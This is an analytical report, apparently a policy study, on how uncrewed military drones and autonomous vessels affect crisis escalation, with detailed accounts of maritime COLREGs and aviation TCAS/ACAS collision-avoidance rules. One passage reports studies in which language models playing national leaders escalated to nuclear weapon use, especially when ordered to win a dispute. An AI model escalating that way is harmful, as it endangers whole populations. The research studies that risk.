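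Almost everything governments did in the earlier cases would be difficult here. Washington could summon the Russian ambassador in 2023 because it had film of a Russian jet. Britain had nobody to protest to about the object over the tanker, and no operator to demand flight data from. It also couldn't easily send a fighter after something its radar hadn't detected. The legal basis for a complaint is uncertain too. The position is well outside Britain's territorial sea, so a foreign military drone could lawfully have been there, and the duty of due regard in air law protects civil aircraft, not military aircraft such as an RAF tanker.

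A government in this position can easily let a rival keep sending drones without consequence by treating every unknown object as a stray balloon, or start a needless dispute by wrongly blaming the rival. A collision with the tanker would have made the choice much harder, because the government would have faced a dead crew and public anger, still without a proven culprit. The restraint that follows the loss of an uncrewed craft therefore does little to prevent escalation when the other aircraft is crewed.

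### Wargames with and without a crew

Real incidents differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard. Lin-Greenberg therefore designed wargames that were identical except for the aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience, randomly assigned them to seven teams and had each team act as a US planning cell at an air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia, which is in a territorial dispute with an American ally, shoots down a US reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. He told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander.

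| What the teams did | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to degrade Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not show how other people would behave in another crisis.

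The teams' discussions partly explain the difference. Members of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." In the crewed games, an Army colonel said that the gloves were off, and two teams were prepared to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even so, every team talked mostly about preventing further attacks rather than revenge.

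All four drone teams responded to the loss. One moved its flights away from the border, and another chose a show of force. A third raised the alert level of US forces and sent another reconnaissance flight to demonstrate resolve. The fourth proposed to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. That plan avoids immediate escalation, but it puts pilots into the next encounter, where a similar missile could kill someone.

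Seven teams are a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar shootdown. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone. The difference remained even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft survived, whether rescued or captured, so deaths alone do not explain it.

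These results apply most directly to the scripted situation, in which American officers advise on the loss of a single drone that is fairly old, unarmed and remotely operated. The games had no opposing team, so Katunia never reacted. Elected leaders, who have to face the public, might choose differently, and so might officers from another country. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if attacks continue, sooner for a state with few drones than for one with many.

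*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the systems' level of autonomy to show resolve.

That second finding is a problem for governments that hope to defuse a crisis by signalling. A government can show resolve by giving a craft more autonomy only if its rival can see the change, and outsiders can't readily tell whether a craft is under remote control or acting by itself. One side might therefore accept the danger of greater autonomy to send a message that the other never receives. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

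RAND calls its work exploratory, and a single game can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it happens. The game doesn't contradict Lin-Greenberg's results, because his players had half an hour to think about a machine that was already lost, while the escalation in RAND's game came from machines that acted before their commanders had thought about what to do. People may respond with restraint to the loss of a drone and still end up in a larger fight than they wanted if the machines act first.

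Knowing that a rival has AI may matter less than how the AI behaves. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes 2023 crisis games in which researchers randomly varied the rival state's level of AI and saw no effect on the human players' strategies.

Researchers have also put language models in the role of national leaders. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, cite a study by Kenneth Payne in which tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of simulations. In their own games, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war as long as the models set their own aims. Nuclear weapons were used once one side was explicitly ordered to settle the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to know the cause. Such simulations test possible advisers to governments, not the software that steers a drone, so they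 have little bearing on an encounter at sea. The models' sensitivity to a stated objective is still relevant to anyone who writes a craft's orders.

### A half-rung on the ladder

Strategists often picture a conflict as a ladder on which each rung is more violent than the one below. Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer who also wrote the CNAS study, suggests in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that uncrewed craft add a "half-rung" between a diplomatic protest and an attack that kills people. A government could now destroy a machine to show that it was serious, and its rival could absorb the loss without having to avenge anyone.

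The argument is a version of the stability-instability paradox from nuclear strategy. Two states that both fear nuclear war may feel freer to fight small wars, because each trusts the other not to let them grow. Shugart similarly expects drones to lead to more contests, including bloodless violence, but also to more chances to stop before anyone dies.

Shugart developed the idea alongside an exercise that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes the scenario, set six years ahead. The United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines against China in the South China Sea, and both powers bring large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines. Shugart concluded from such exercises that states in a severe crisis might set aside rules that protect uncrewed craft because these craft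 are useful targets.

Critics can reply that cheaper losses will invite more clashes. The overall risk depends on two numbers:

expected escalations = number of incidents × chance that each one escalates

Suppose that replacing crewed aircraft with drones cuts the chance that an incident escalates to a quarter. If there are then three times as many incidents, the overall risk of escalation falls by 25 percent. If there are five times as many, it rises by 25 percent. Nobody has measured how real uncrewed craft change either the number of incidents or the chance that each one escalates, so even if the findings from Lin-Greenberg's wargames are correct, it is still unknown whether drones make war less likely.

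Some evidence suggests that incidents would become more frequent. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft when it was a drone, although he thinks the mild responses still keep escalation under control. Iran's claim that it spared the patrol plane in 2019 is consistent with this greater willingness to act against drones. The Black Sea collision is too, since the Russian pilot would have risked American lives by flying that way around a crewed aircraft. Shugart notes that the manoeuvres would have broken a US-Russian agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

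An attack on an uncrewed craft also works as a half-rung only if both sides consider it equally serious. A navy might destroy a sensor drone as a warning, while the drone's owner, who relied on it to spot incoming missiles, sees preparation for an attack. CNAS lists a state's reaction to losing an uncrewed craft among the things outsiders can't verify, because it depends on intentions that may change. A government that acts on a wrong guess about that reaction risks inadvertent escalation.

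The half-rung argument fits the incidents so far better than the reply does, at least for isolated losses outside a war. The reply becomes stronger as fleets grow, because a rival has few opportunities to harass four small uncrewed boats but would have one every day with hundreds.

### Why the record says little about autonomous craft

Almost every craft in these incidents had a human operator, and people chose the response in every incident. The American glider that China seized and the Russian attack drones are only partial exceptions, because they followed stored instructions but did not react to the craft they met. None of the incidents involved two autonomous systems responding to each other, which is the situation that worries the pessimists.

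Even for remotely operated craft, there have been too few incidents to be reassuring. Six of the better-known incidents were between states that were not at war with each other: the Russian drone over Turkey, the glider, the Global Hawk, the two Saildrone seizures and the Black Sea collision. None led to war. If each had the same independent chance of leading to war, that chance could have been as high as 39 percent, and all six would still have ended peacefully one time in twenty. Including the lesser-known incidents would lower this upper limit. The same calculation can't be done for encounters between two autonomous craft, because there are no known cases.

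The known incidents are also not a fair sample. Attackers usually pick targets they expect to get away with hitting, so most recorded attacks are ones where restraint was likely. Governments can also hide the loss of a drone, and they have most reason to do so when they don't want to respond. Lin-Greenberg answers the related worry that states send drones only where little is at stake by pointing out that China flies them over contested waters and the United States has sent them to the Baltic. His answer addresses where states send their drones, but not how their rivals choose which ones to attack.

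Incidents involving crewed craft rarely lead to war either, so the absence of war after the loss of a drone does not prove that the lack of a crew prevented it. In 1969 North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans. The United States assembled a large force nearby but didn't strike. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane, and China held the plane's crew for 11 days before the two governments settled the matter. Kempkey and colleagues similarly argue that although the proxy conflicts of the Cold War never became a war between the great powers, the danger was always high. In their view, governments contained it, sometimes barely, because they could talk to each other and had hours to decide.

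Leys conceded in 2018 that there were no historical data on autonomous weapons, but argued that making educated guesses was less risky than waiting for the technology to mature. The 2019 case shows that such guesses have to account for how much time there is to decide. Trump had about a day between the missile that hit the Global Hawk and the strikes he called off. Two autonomous craft would exchange fire without that delay, though their governments might still have a day to decide how to respond.

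## How do ships avoid collision, and can uncrewed ships follow the same rules?

If two vessels pass each other safely, their governments have nothing to decide. Ships of every nation do this daily, mostly without their crews speaking to each other, because they all follow the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which set out who gives way and how. Both crews have learned this convention before they meet, whereas the language models in the cat-and-dog game had no such shared convention.

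Warships have to follow the COLREGs too. The rules apply to all vessels on the high seas and in connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate, and the American statute reproduced in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* applies them to "all vessels, public and private". A government may make special rules for its warships' signal lights, and may adapt the lights and sound signals of a vessel that can't carry the standard ones because of its design, but neither exception covers steering.

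A craft doesn't need a crew to count as a vessel. The US government's edition of the rules, NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (July 2026), defines a vessel as "every description of watercraft" that is used or could be used as transport on water. A lawyer could argue that a small sensor drone transports nothing and so isn't a vessel, but if a navy won that argument, other ships wouldn't have to give way to its drone either.

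### How the rules divide the work

At all times, every ship must keep a lookout by sight, hearing and any other suitable means, and go slowly enough to stop or turn in time. It must also work out whether there is a risk of collision, and assume there is if in doubt. The classic test is whether the other ship gets closer while its compass bearing (its direction from the observer) hardly changes. If so, the two ships are on course to reach the same place at the same time.

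When two ships with engines can see each other and might collide, the COLREGs sort the encounter into one of three types.

| Encounter | How to recognise it | Who moves |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | One ship comes up on the other from behind, more than 22.5 degrees aft of a line straight out from its side | The overtaking ship |
| Head-on | The ships are on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn right |
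| Crossing | The ships' paths cross at some other angle | The ship that has the other on its right |

When one ship overtakes another or two ships cross, the ship that must keep clear is called the give-way vessel. It must act early and make a substantial change of course or speed, and in a crossing it should avoid passing ahead of the other ship. The other ship, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed so that its path is predictable. A head-on encounter is symmetrical, so the rules require both ships to turn to starboard.

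The stand-on vessel may act once the other ship is clearly not doing enough to avoid a collision, and it must act once the two are so close that the other ship can no longer prevent one alone. If it acts before it has to in a crossing, it should if possible avoid turning left if the other ship is on its left.

Ships with engines also keep clear of sailing boats, boats fishing with nets, and vessels that can't manoeuvre normally. In fog, when ships detect each other only by radar, neither is the stand-on vessel and both have to act. The three types of encounter don't apply under water either, because submerged vehicles are never in sight of one another, so Deeks's two fleets would have had no rule for who should move.

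Rule 2 covers whatever the other rules leave out. Following the rules doesn't excuse a crew that neglects the ordinary precautions of good seamanship, and a ship may depart from the rules when it has to avoid immediate danger.

### A crossing, worked through

Suppose ship A is heading north at 12 knots, or 12 nautical miles an hour. Ship B is 6 miles east and 6.4 miles north of it, heading west at the same speed. B's compass bearing from A is 43 degrees at the start, 42 degrees after 10 minutes and 40 degrees after 20, as the distance between them falls from 8.8 miles to 3.1. The bearing has hardly changed, so there is a risk of collision.

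Navigators measure the danger by the closest point of approach, the moment when two ships on steady courses will be nearest to each other. If r is B's position relative to A, and v is B's velocity relative to A, then

time to closest approach: t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

distance at closest approach: |r + vt|

Here r = (6, 6.4) and v = (−12, −12), with east and north positive. The ships will be closest after 31 minutes, at a distance of 0.28 miles (about 520 metres). That is uncomfortably close for large ships in the open sea.

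B is on A's right, so A gives way and B stands on. The table shows what happens if the ships act after 10 minutes, assuming each change takes effect at once.

| Action | Closest approach (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| Neither ship acts | 0.28 |
| A turns right by 5 degrees | 0.54 |
| A turns right by 35 degrees | 2.1 |
| A turns right by 35 degrees, B turns right by 35 | 3.6 |
| A turns right by 35 degrees, B turns left by 35 | 0.28 |
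| A turns right by 35 degrees, B slows to 2 knots | 0.02 |

A's large turn prevents a collision as long as B does what the rules require. If B also turns, but to the left, the ships are at risk of colliding again and have less time to avoid it, so a stand-on vessel should avoid turning left.

In this encounter, slowing down is the most dangerous choice in the table, although stopping looks like the safest response for a machine when its software can't make sense of a situation or its link drops. A has turned to pass behind B, but B has slowed and is now in A's path. Their centres pass 33 metres apart, which for large ships is a collision. A loaded tanker couldn't slow that quickly, but a small uncrewed boat could.

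### When two programs classify the encounter differently

The COLREGs describe a head-on encounter as one in which the other ship is "ahead or nearly ahead", without giving an angle. One navy's programmers might draw the line at 3 degrees off the bow and another's at 8. If two ships are on a collision course and each is 5 degrees off the other's bow, the first navy's program will classify the encounter as a crossing and the second's will classify it as head-on.

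This disagreement usually does no harm. Suppose B is on A's right. A must turn right if the encounter is head-on, and should normally turn right if it is a crossing, because A is then the give-way vessel. B either turns right too or holds its course, and both are compatible with A's turn. The main danger is that A might turn only half as far as necessary because its software predicts that B will turn too.

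The problem is more serious if sensors put the other ship on the wrong side. Suppose B is 2 degrees to the right of A's bow, and both programs treat anything more than 1 degree off the bow as a crossing. Waves swing a small boat by several degrees, and a 4-degree error would make B appear 2 degrees to A's left. A's program then assigns A the stand-on role. B's program, which correctly places A on the left, assigns B the same role. Both hold their course while closing at 24 knots, which leaves five minutes once they are 2 miles apart. Under the rules, a ship in any doubt must assume the encounter is head-on, so both would turn right. But a programmer has to decide how close to the bow counts as doubtful, and 1 degree is too narrow a margin for a small boat.

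The most dangerous pairing may involve two ships that would have missed each other. For example, ship A is heading north and ship B is heading south, both at 12 knots. They are 6 miles apart on parallel tracks, and each has the other's track half a mile to its right. A's owner wants at least a mile of clearance, so A's program detects a risk of collision, classifies the encounter as head-on and turns 30 degrees to the right. B's owner accepts half a mile, so B's program detects no risk. No rule then governs which way B should turn, and its program turns 20 degrees to the left to widen the gap.

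| Who meets whom | Closest approach (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| Neither ship turns | 0.5 |
| Two ships with A's program | 2.6 |
| Two ships with B's program | 2.5 |
| One ship with each program | 0.02 |

The mixed pair comes within about 46 metres, a danger that neither navy would find by testing its own vessels together.

Crews have made the same mistake. In July 1956 the liners Andrea Doria and Stockholm approached each other in and near fog off Nantucket, under an earlier version of the rules. The Andrea Doria's officers believed from their radar that the Stockholm would pass on their right, and edged left to give it more room. The officer on the Stockholm's bridge judged that the Andrea Doria was on his left and turned right. The ships collided, and 51 people died.

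To apply the overtaking rule, a program has to remember how the encounter began. Under that rule, which the American Code of Federal Regulations (2010) repeats for inland waters, a ship in doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is, and it remains the overtaking ship until it is "finally past and clear". Software that classified the encounter afresh every second would get this wrong, because an overtaking ship that draws alongside can look like a crossing one.

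### What is hard to put into code

The COLREGs were written for people and leave many terms open to interpretation. Ships must act "in ample time", pass at "a safe distance" and make turns that are "readily apparent". Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* that court rulings and custom have filled in some of the gaps. Courts have taken an apparent turn to mean at least 35 degrees, and common practice often requires at least 30, but neither number is in the rules. One program they discuss correctly ruled out left turns in head-on encounters, but it did not evidently favor turns large enough for the other ship to notice. Courts have found ships partly to blame for collisions after turns that were too small.

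Distances are even less settled. On a crewed ship, the captain's standing orders set how close other vessels may come, and this distance varies from captain to captain. A program needs at least two distances, one at which it starts to give way and one at which, as the stand-on vessel, it stops waiting for the other ship to do so. Suppose ship A starts to give way at 4 miles, while ship B, the stand-on vessel, stops waiting at 5. B will always act before A does, so the division of roles breaks down even though each number looks sensible by itself.

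The point of last resort is easier to calculate. A program can check every combination of course and speed, and if none avoids a collision while the other ship keeps its course and speed, both ships have to act. It is less clear what they should do then. Naval training has tended to discourage turning left to avoid a ship on the left, even at that stage, but most courts haven't blamed ships that did so.

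The rules also assign roles to pairs of ships, so three ships can receive conflicting instructions. If they converge on one point from evenly spaced directions, each must give way to the ship on its right and hold its course for the ship on its left. All three could turn right and circle past each other like cars at a roundabout, but no rule explicitly requires this, so their officers would have to work it out through good seamanship. Five ships form ten pairs, and a turn that suits one pair can create a new danger for another.

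Seamanship depends partly on guessing what the other ship will do, which is harder when that ship has no crew. In the North Atlantic case reported by CHIRP Maritime, the crew thought an uncrewed vessel was adrift and steered around it, but it then sped up and crossed their bow.

Both sides can be criticised under the COLREGs. A vessel counts as under way unless it is anchored, tied up or aground, so the crew couldn't assume that the drifting vessel would stay put. They also turned only enough to widen the gap by 0.2 or 0.3 miles. If they did this 5 miles away, they needed to turn only about 3 degrees, which the uncrewed vessel's sensors or operator could easily have missed. The uncrewed vessel, in turn, sped up in front of a large ship at close range, which was hardly good seamanship. But a vessel whose survey work restricts its movements has priority over ordinary traffic, so the uncrewed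 vessel's operator might have had a defence.

CHIRP advises crews to treat uncrewed vessels like any others and not to pass closer to them just because they are small. It also recommends calling them by radio, even though no one is aboard. The person responsible for the vessel should answer from ashore, and has the same duty to keep a lookout as a captain on the bridge.

### Scoring compliance

Developers have often claimed that their software complies with the COLREGs without saying which rules they meant or how well it followed them. Woerner and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed replacing such claims with a "road test", like a driving test for vessels. Their method scores an encounter from the vessels' recorded tracks. The safety score depends on how close the vessels came and how they were facing at that moment, while separate scores rate compliance with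 each rule from 0 to 100 percent. A ship that makes the correct turn but still passes too close can score well on compliance and poorly on safety. Whoever runs the test chooses the settings and the pass mark.

The US Navy's research office later funded a more detailed method, which scores each run from 0 to 1 using 12 measures of safety, rule-following and mission progress. Closeness to the other ship counts three times as much as an ordinary measure and crossing its bow counts twice as much, and a zero on either means the run fails.

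In one simulated crossing, a vessel changed course and speed several times before passing behind the other ship, and scored 0.74. In a second run, it made one clear turn and scored 0.99. It passed at 1.89 miles in the first run and 1.97 in the second, both slightly inside the 2-mile minimum, so a score based only on distance would have been about the same for both. Nearly all the difference came from how confusing the vessel's movements would have been to the other ship.

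The Navy-funded method covers a narrow range of situations. It deals with two vessels on the open ocean, and leaves out:

- encounters among several vessels
- fog
- lights, sound signals and radio calls
- the choice of a safe speed
- last-moment manoeuvres.

The software's developers ran their sea trials in calm weather with no other traffic, and they have not set a pass mark. One possibility is to run trained naval officers through the same scenarios in a simulator and see whether the software does as well. That would be a fair standard for ordinary traffic, although officers who do well in a simulator also rely on interpreting another crew's behaviour.

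A high score is also weaker evidence of how software will handle another autonomous vessel than it appears to be. The method tests software against both ships that obey the rules and ships that break them, which is better than using only obedient ones. But B's left turn in the half-mile example would look harmless unless the test ship happened to be programmed to keep a mile of clearance. No public test seems to have run two rival navies' avoidance programs against each other.

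Such a test wouldn't require either side to disclose its code, because both methods can score an encounter mainly from positions, courses and speeds. Each navy could run its own vessel through an agreed set of encounters and hand over the tracks, which contain little that a rival's radar couldn't record at sea. The tracks alone would show when each vessel starts to give way and to which side.

### A code that leaves out navies

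The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July as a voluntary standard for cargo ships on international voyages that fall under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. These are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume), according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The IMO also invites governments to apply the code to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

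The code keeps the COLREGs as the standard for avoiding collisions. An autonomous ship must be able to follow them, and people must be able to override its navigation system. One human master, who may be ashore, is responsible for the ship at all times. Changes of course and speed must be "timely", but the code gives no distances or angles, so two approved ships could still use the incompatible thresholds described above.

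Each ship also needs a fallback state, a planned condition that it enters when it can no longer operate within its limits, for instance after losing its link. If the designers choose stopping as the fallback, a ship that loses its link while standing on could do what B did when it slowed to 2 knots.

The target dates for a binding version of the code are 1 July 2030 for adoption and 1 January 2032 for entry into force, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Governments are first supposed to gather experience with the voluntary code, but in May the working group ran out of time to design that phase and left it for a meeting in December 2026. The steps IMO has announced include a possible new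 chapter of SOLAS but do not include changing the COLREGs, although Woerner and colleagues recommended changes in 2018 to accommodate autonomous vessels.

The code doesn't apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service. So although the US Navy's Seahawk has to obey the COLREGs, the code doesn't require anyone to certify that its software can. A navy would have good reason to adopt the code's standards voluntarily, since its vessels share the sea with merchant ships, but a rival would have to take the navy's word that its vessels met them.

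The COLREGs also assume that both ships are trying to get past each other. But a navy may want to follow, block or inspect a foreign vessel, and it can easily exploit an uncrewed craft that always obeys the rules. A patrol boat can repeatedly approach from the craft's right, making it give way each time and gradually pushing it off its route or towards the coast. This would be a simple form of what Scharre called behavioural hacking, and the patrol boat's crew would need to know only the published rules. The craft's owner could program it to stop giving way after the third approach, but then an innocent ship that approached fourth couldn't rely on it to move.

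## How do aircraft avoid collision, and does the method extend to military drones?

Warships must follow the same collision rules as merchant ships, but military aircraft over the high seas must only fly with due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. Civil aviation is still worth studying as a model for rival drones, because airliners already carry systems that coordinate which aircraft will climb and which will descend in the last half-minute before a potential collision.

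That equipment is a last resort. Before it comes into play, pilots follow right-of-way rules and controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart.

### Right of way and separation

The right-of-way rules for aircraft are in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, *Rules of the Air* (2024), maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. They closely resemble the rules at sea. Two aircraft that meet head-on both turn right. When two aircraft converge at about the same height, the one that has the other on its right gives way, and the other holds its heading and speed. The aircraft that gives way must not pass over, under or in front of the other unless it stays well clear. An overtaking aircraft turns right and keeps out of the way until it is entirely past.

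States copy these conventions into their own law. The UK CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way* repeats them almost word for word. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, also have both aircraft turn right when they meet head-on, so a British and an American pilot will turn the same way without having spoken.

The rules only help if somebody sees the other aircraft in time. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 960 knots. If visibility is 10 kilometres, the pilots have about 20 seconds between the first possible sighting and a collision.

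Air traffic controllers are meant to prevent such meetings. In controlled airspace, they clear each aircraft for a particular route and height. Annex 2 also assigns cruising heights by direction of flight, so aircraft flying in opposite directions are normally at least 1,000 feet apart. Controllers need to locate each aircraft and talk to its crew, and they may not be able to do either with a foreign military drone.

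### How two aircraft agree who climbs

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, engineers first tried to build warning devices that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical, according to a booklet by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, because two aircraft need a reliable communication link to choose complementary escape manoeuvres.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) links aircraft through their transponders, which most aircraft already carried. A transponder is a radio that replies automatically when a ground radar interrogates it, and TCAS lets aircraft interrogate each other's transponders in the same way. The FAA has required the full system since 1994 on civilian turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats.

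A modern transponder broadcasts a unique 24-bit address about once a second. When TCAS on a second aircraft picks up the broadcast, it sends an interrogation to that address. It works out the first aircraft's distance and direction from the reply, which also contains that aircraft's height. TCAS repeats the interrogation every five seconds at long range and every second as the aircraft get closer.

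It then estimates the time left before the closest approach, which engineers call tau:

tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) / closing speed (knots)

Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when tau falls below 48 seconds, so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, with instructions for avoiding the other aircraft. For the two jets closing at 960 knots, these alerts come at distances of 12.8 and 9.3 nautical miles. TCAS also checks that the aircraft are close in height or soon will be.

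The formula fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, a 35-second threshold would trigger the advisory only when the aircraft were less than 0.2 miles apart. At these heights, TCAS therefore also issues the advisory at a distance of 1.1 miles, however slowly the aircraft are closing.

To choose an advisory, TCAS calculates where its own aircraft would be at the closest approach if it climbed and if it descended. It assumes the pilot will respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It usually picks the direction that gives more separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.

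If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to detect the threat chooses whether to climb or descend and sends a message that rules out the same choice for the other. If the first is going to climb, the other's TCAS has to choose a descent.

Sometimes both systems detect the threat at the same moment and both select a climb. The aircraft with the higher address then descends instead. No two aircraft should have the same address, so one address should always be higher.

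If the two jets are flying level at the same height when the resolution advisory comes, 35 seconds before they would meet, each can climb or descend about 700 feet in that time. This figure relies on the assumptions about pilots built into TCAS.

| What the aircraft do | Vertical separation when they meet |
|---|---|
| One climbs, one descends | About 1,400 feet |
| One climbs, one stays level | About 700 feet |
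| Both climb | None |

The two craft that met head-on had no shared rule for choosing sides, because their designers had never agreed on one. The tie-break gives aircraft such a rule by comparing their addresses. It works because the two addresses differ, even though a higher address has no other significance.

TCAS also limits the corridor problem, in which two aircraft keep switching sides. If the situation changes after the first advisories, only the aircraft with the lower address may start a reversal, and the other then follows. A reversal can happen only once in an encounter between two aircraft with TCAS.

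Several manufacturers build the equipment to a common standard, and aircraft from different countries use it with each other every day. They exchange a direction and an address, and neither needs details of the other's software. Different versions of the software also work together. When the FAA published its booklet, it expected three versions to be in service at once, and a newer version can coordinate a reversal with any of them. For the ten navies in the earlier example, a shared protocol would mean checking 30 types of craft against one standard instead of testing 405 pairings.

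A standard doesn't prevent every surprise. The developers of TCAS ran millions of simulations, and a study of radar data found that aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet in 90 percent of cases. In service they often moved much farther, which disrupted controllers' work, and the developers had to revise the software. The FAA's safety studies also found that TCAS would cause some new near-collisions but reduce the total by more than 90 percent.

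### When one crew obeyed the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard was flying west over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A Boeing cargo jet registered in Bahrain, with two pilots aboard, was flying north at the same height. The Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. The one controller on duty was moving between two radar screens about ten feet apart. Maintenance work had shut down the visual collision warning and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't reach Zurich.

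FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the sequence of events, from which this table is taken.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
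| 13 | | Crew tells the controller that it is descending |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS advised them to climb. The copilot pointed this out, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advisory to descend, and when they reported this by radio, the controller was busy with a third aircraft. The jets collided at 34,890 feet over the town of Überlingen, killing everyone aboard both.

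The two TCAS units had coordinated complementary manoeuvres. The collision resulted from combining two plans, either of which would probably have prevented it alone. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have stayed above it. Nobody used the third option, the right-of-way rules, under which the Boeing should have given way because the Tupolev was on its right.

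Each crew was following its own company's procedures. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as "the most important tool" and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing operator's manual, based on FAA guidance, instructed pilots to follow TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, lists the Tupolev crew's continued descent and the controller's late reaction as immediate causes. It lists incomplete and partly contradictory international and national rules on TCAS among the deeper causes. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, regulators and manufacturers had interpreted ICAO's rules differently because the rules were ambiguous.

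ICAO has since settled that pilots follow the TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, as Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* explains. The developers also finished a new version of the software in 2008. It can detect when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending because one crew has ignored its advisory, and it can then reverse the other crew's advisory.

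Written agreement did not end the problem. In June 2011 a Germanwings airliner and a small business jet, both named in the Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165*, came close to colliding over Switzerland. According to a news summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, the aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 miles horizontally. A controller's clearance had brought them close together, and one crew followed TCAS at first, then went back to the controller's instructions.

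An uncrewed aircraft that carried out advisories automatically would remove the pilot's hesitation, but its designers would still have to decide which instructions take priority when they conflict. If one air force let the operator overrule the avoidance software and another gave the software priority, their drones could collide as the aircraft at Überlingen did, even with identical equipment.

### A successor that handles drones

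TCAS chooses its advisories by rules that engineers wrote, with many special cases. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has developed a family of successors for the FAA, called ACAS X, that derives the choice from a calculation. The engineers model how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including random variation in both. They then assign a very high cost to a near-collision and small costs to alerts and changes of direction. A computer works backwards from the closest approach and calculates, for each possible situation:

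cost of an advisory = its immediate cost + the expected cost of what follows

The results go into a large table. In flight, the system estimates the situation from its sensor data, looks up the options and picks the one with the lowest expected penalty.

For example, suppose a near-collision carries an invented penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries one of 20. If an alert would cut the risk of a near-collision from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent, the expected penalty is 10 points without an alert and 21 with one, so the system does not issue an alert. If an alert would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected penalty is 100 points without an alert and 30 with one, so the system issues the alert. Engineers can trade safety against false alarms by changing the penalties.

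ACAS Xu is the version for large uncrewed aircraft. The American standards body RTCA published the technical standard for it in 2020. Many drones climb too slowly to rely on vertical escape manoeuvres, so ACAS Xu can also advise turns. It can use radar to track aircraft that have no transponder. The drone can carry out the advice by itself, which is useful if the link to its operator is slow or lost.

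When a drone with ACAS Xu meets an aircraft with TCAS, the two systems exchange the same kind of up-or-down message that two TCAS units would, so the second aircraft needs no new equipment. Two drones with ACAS Xu can also coordinate their turns.

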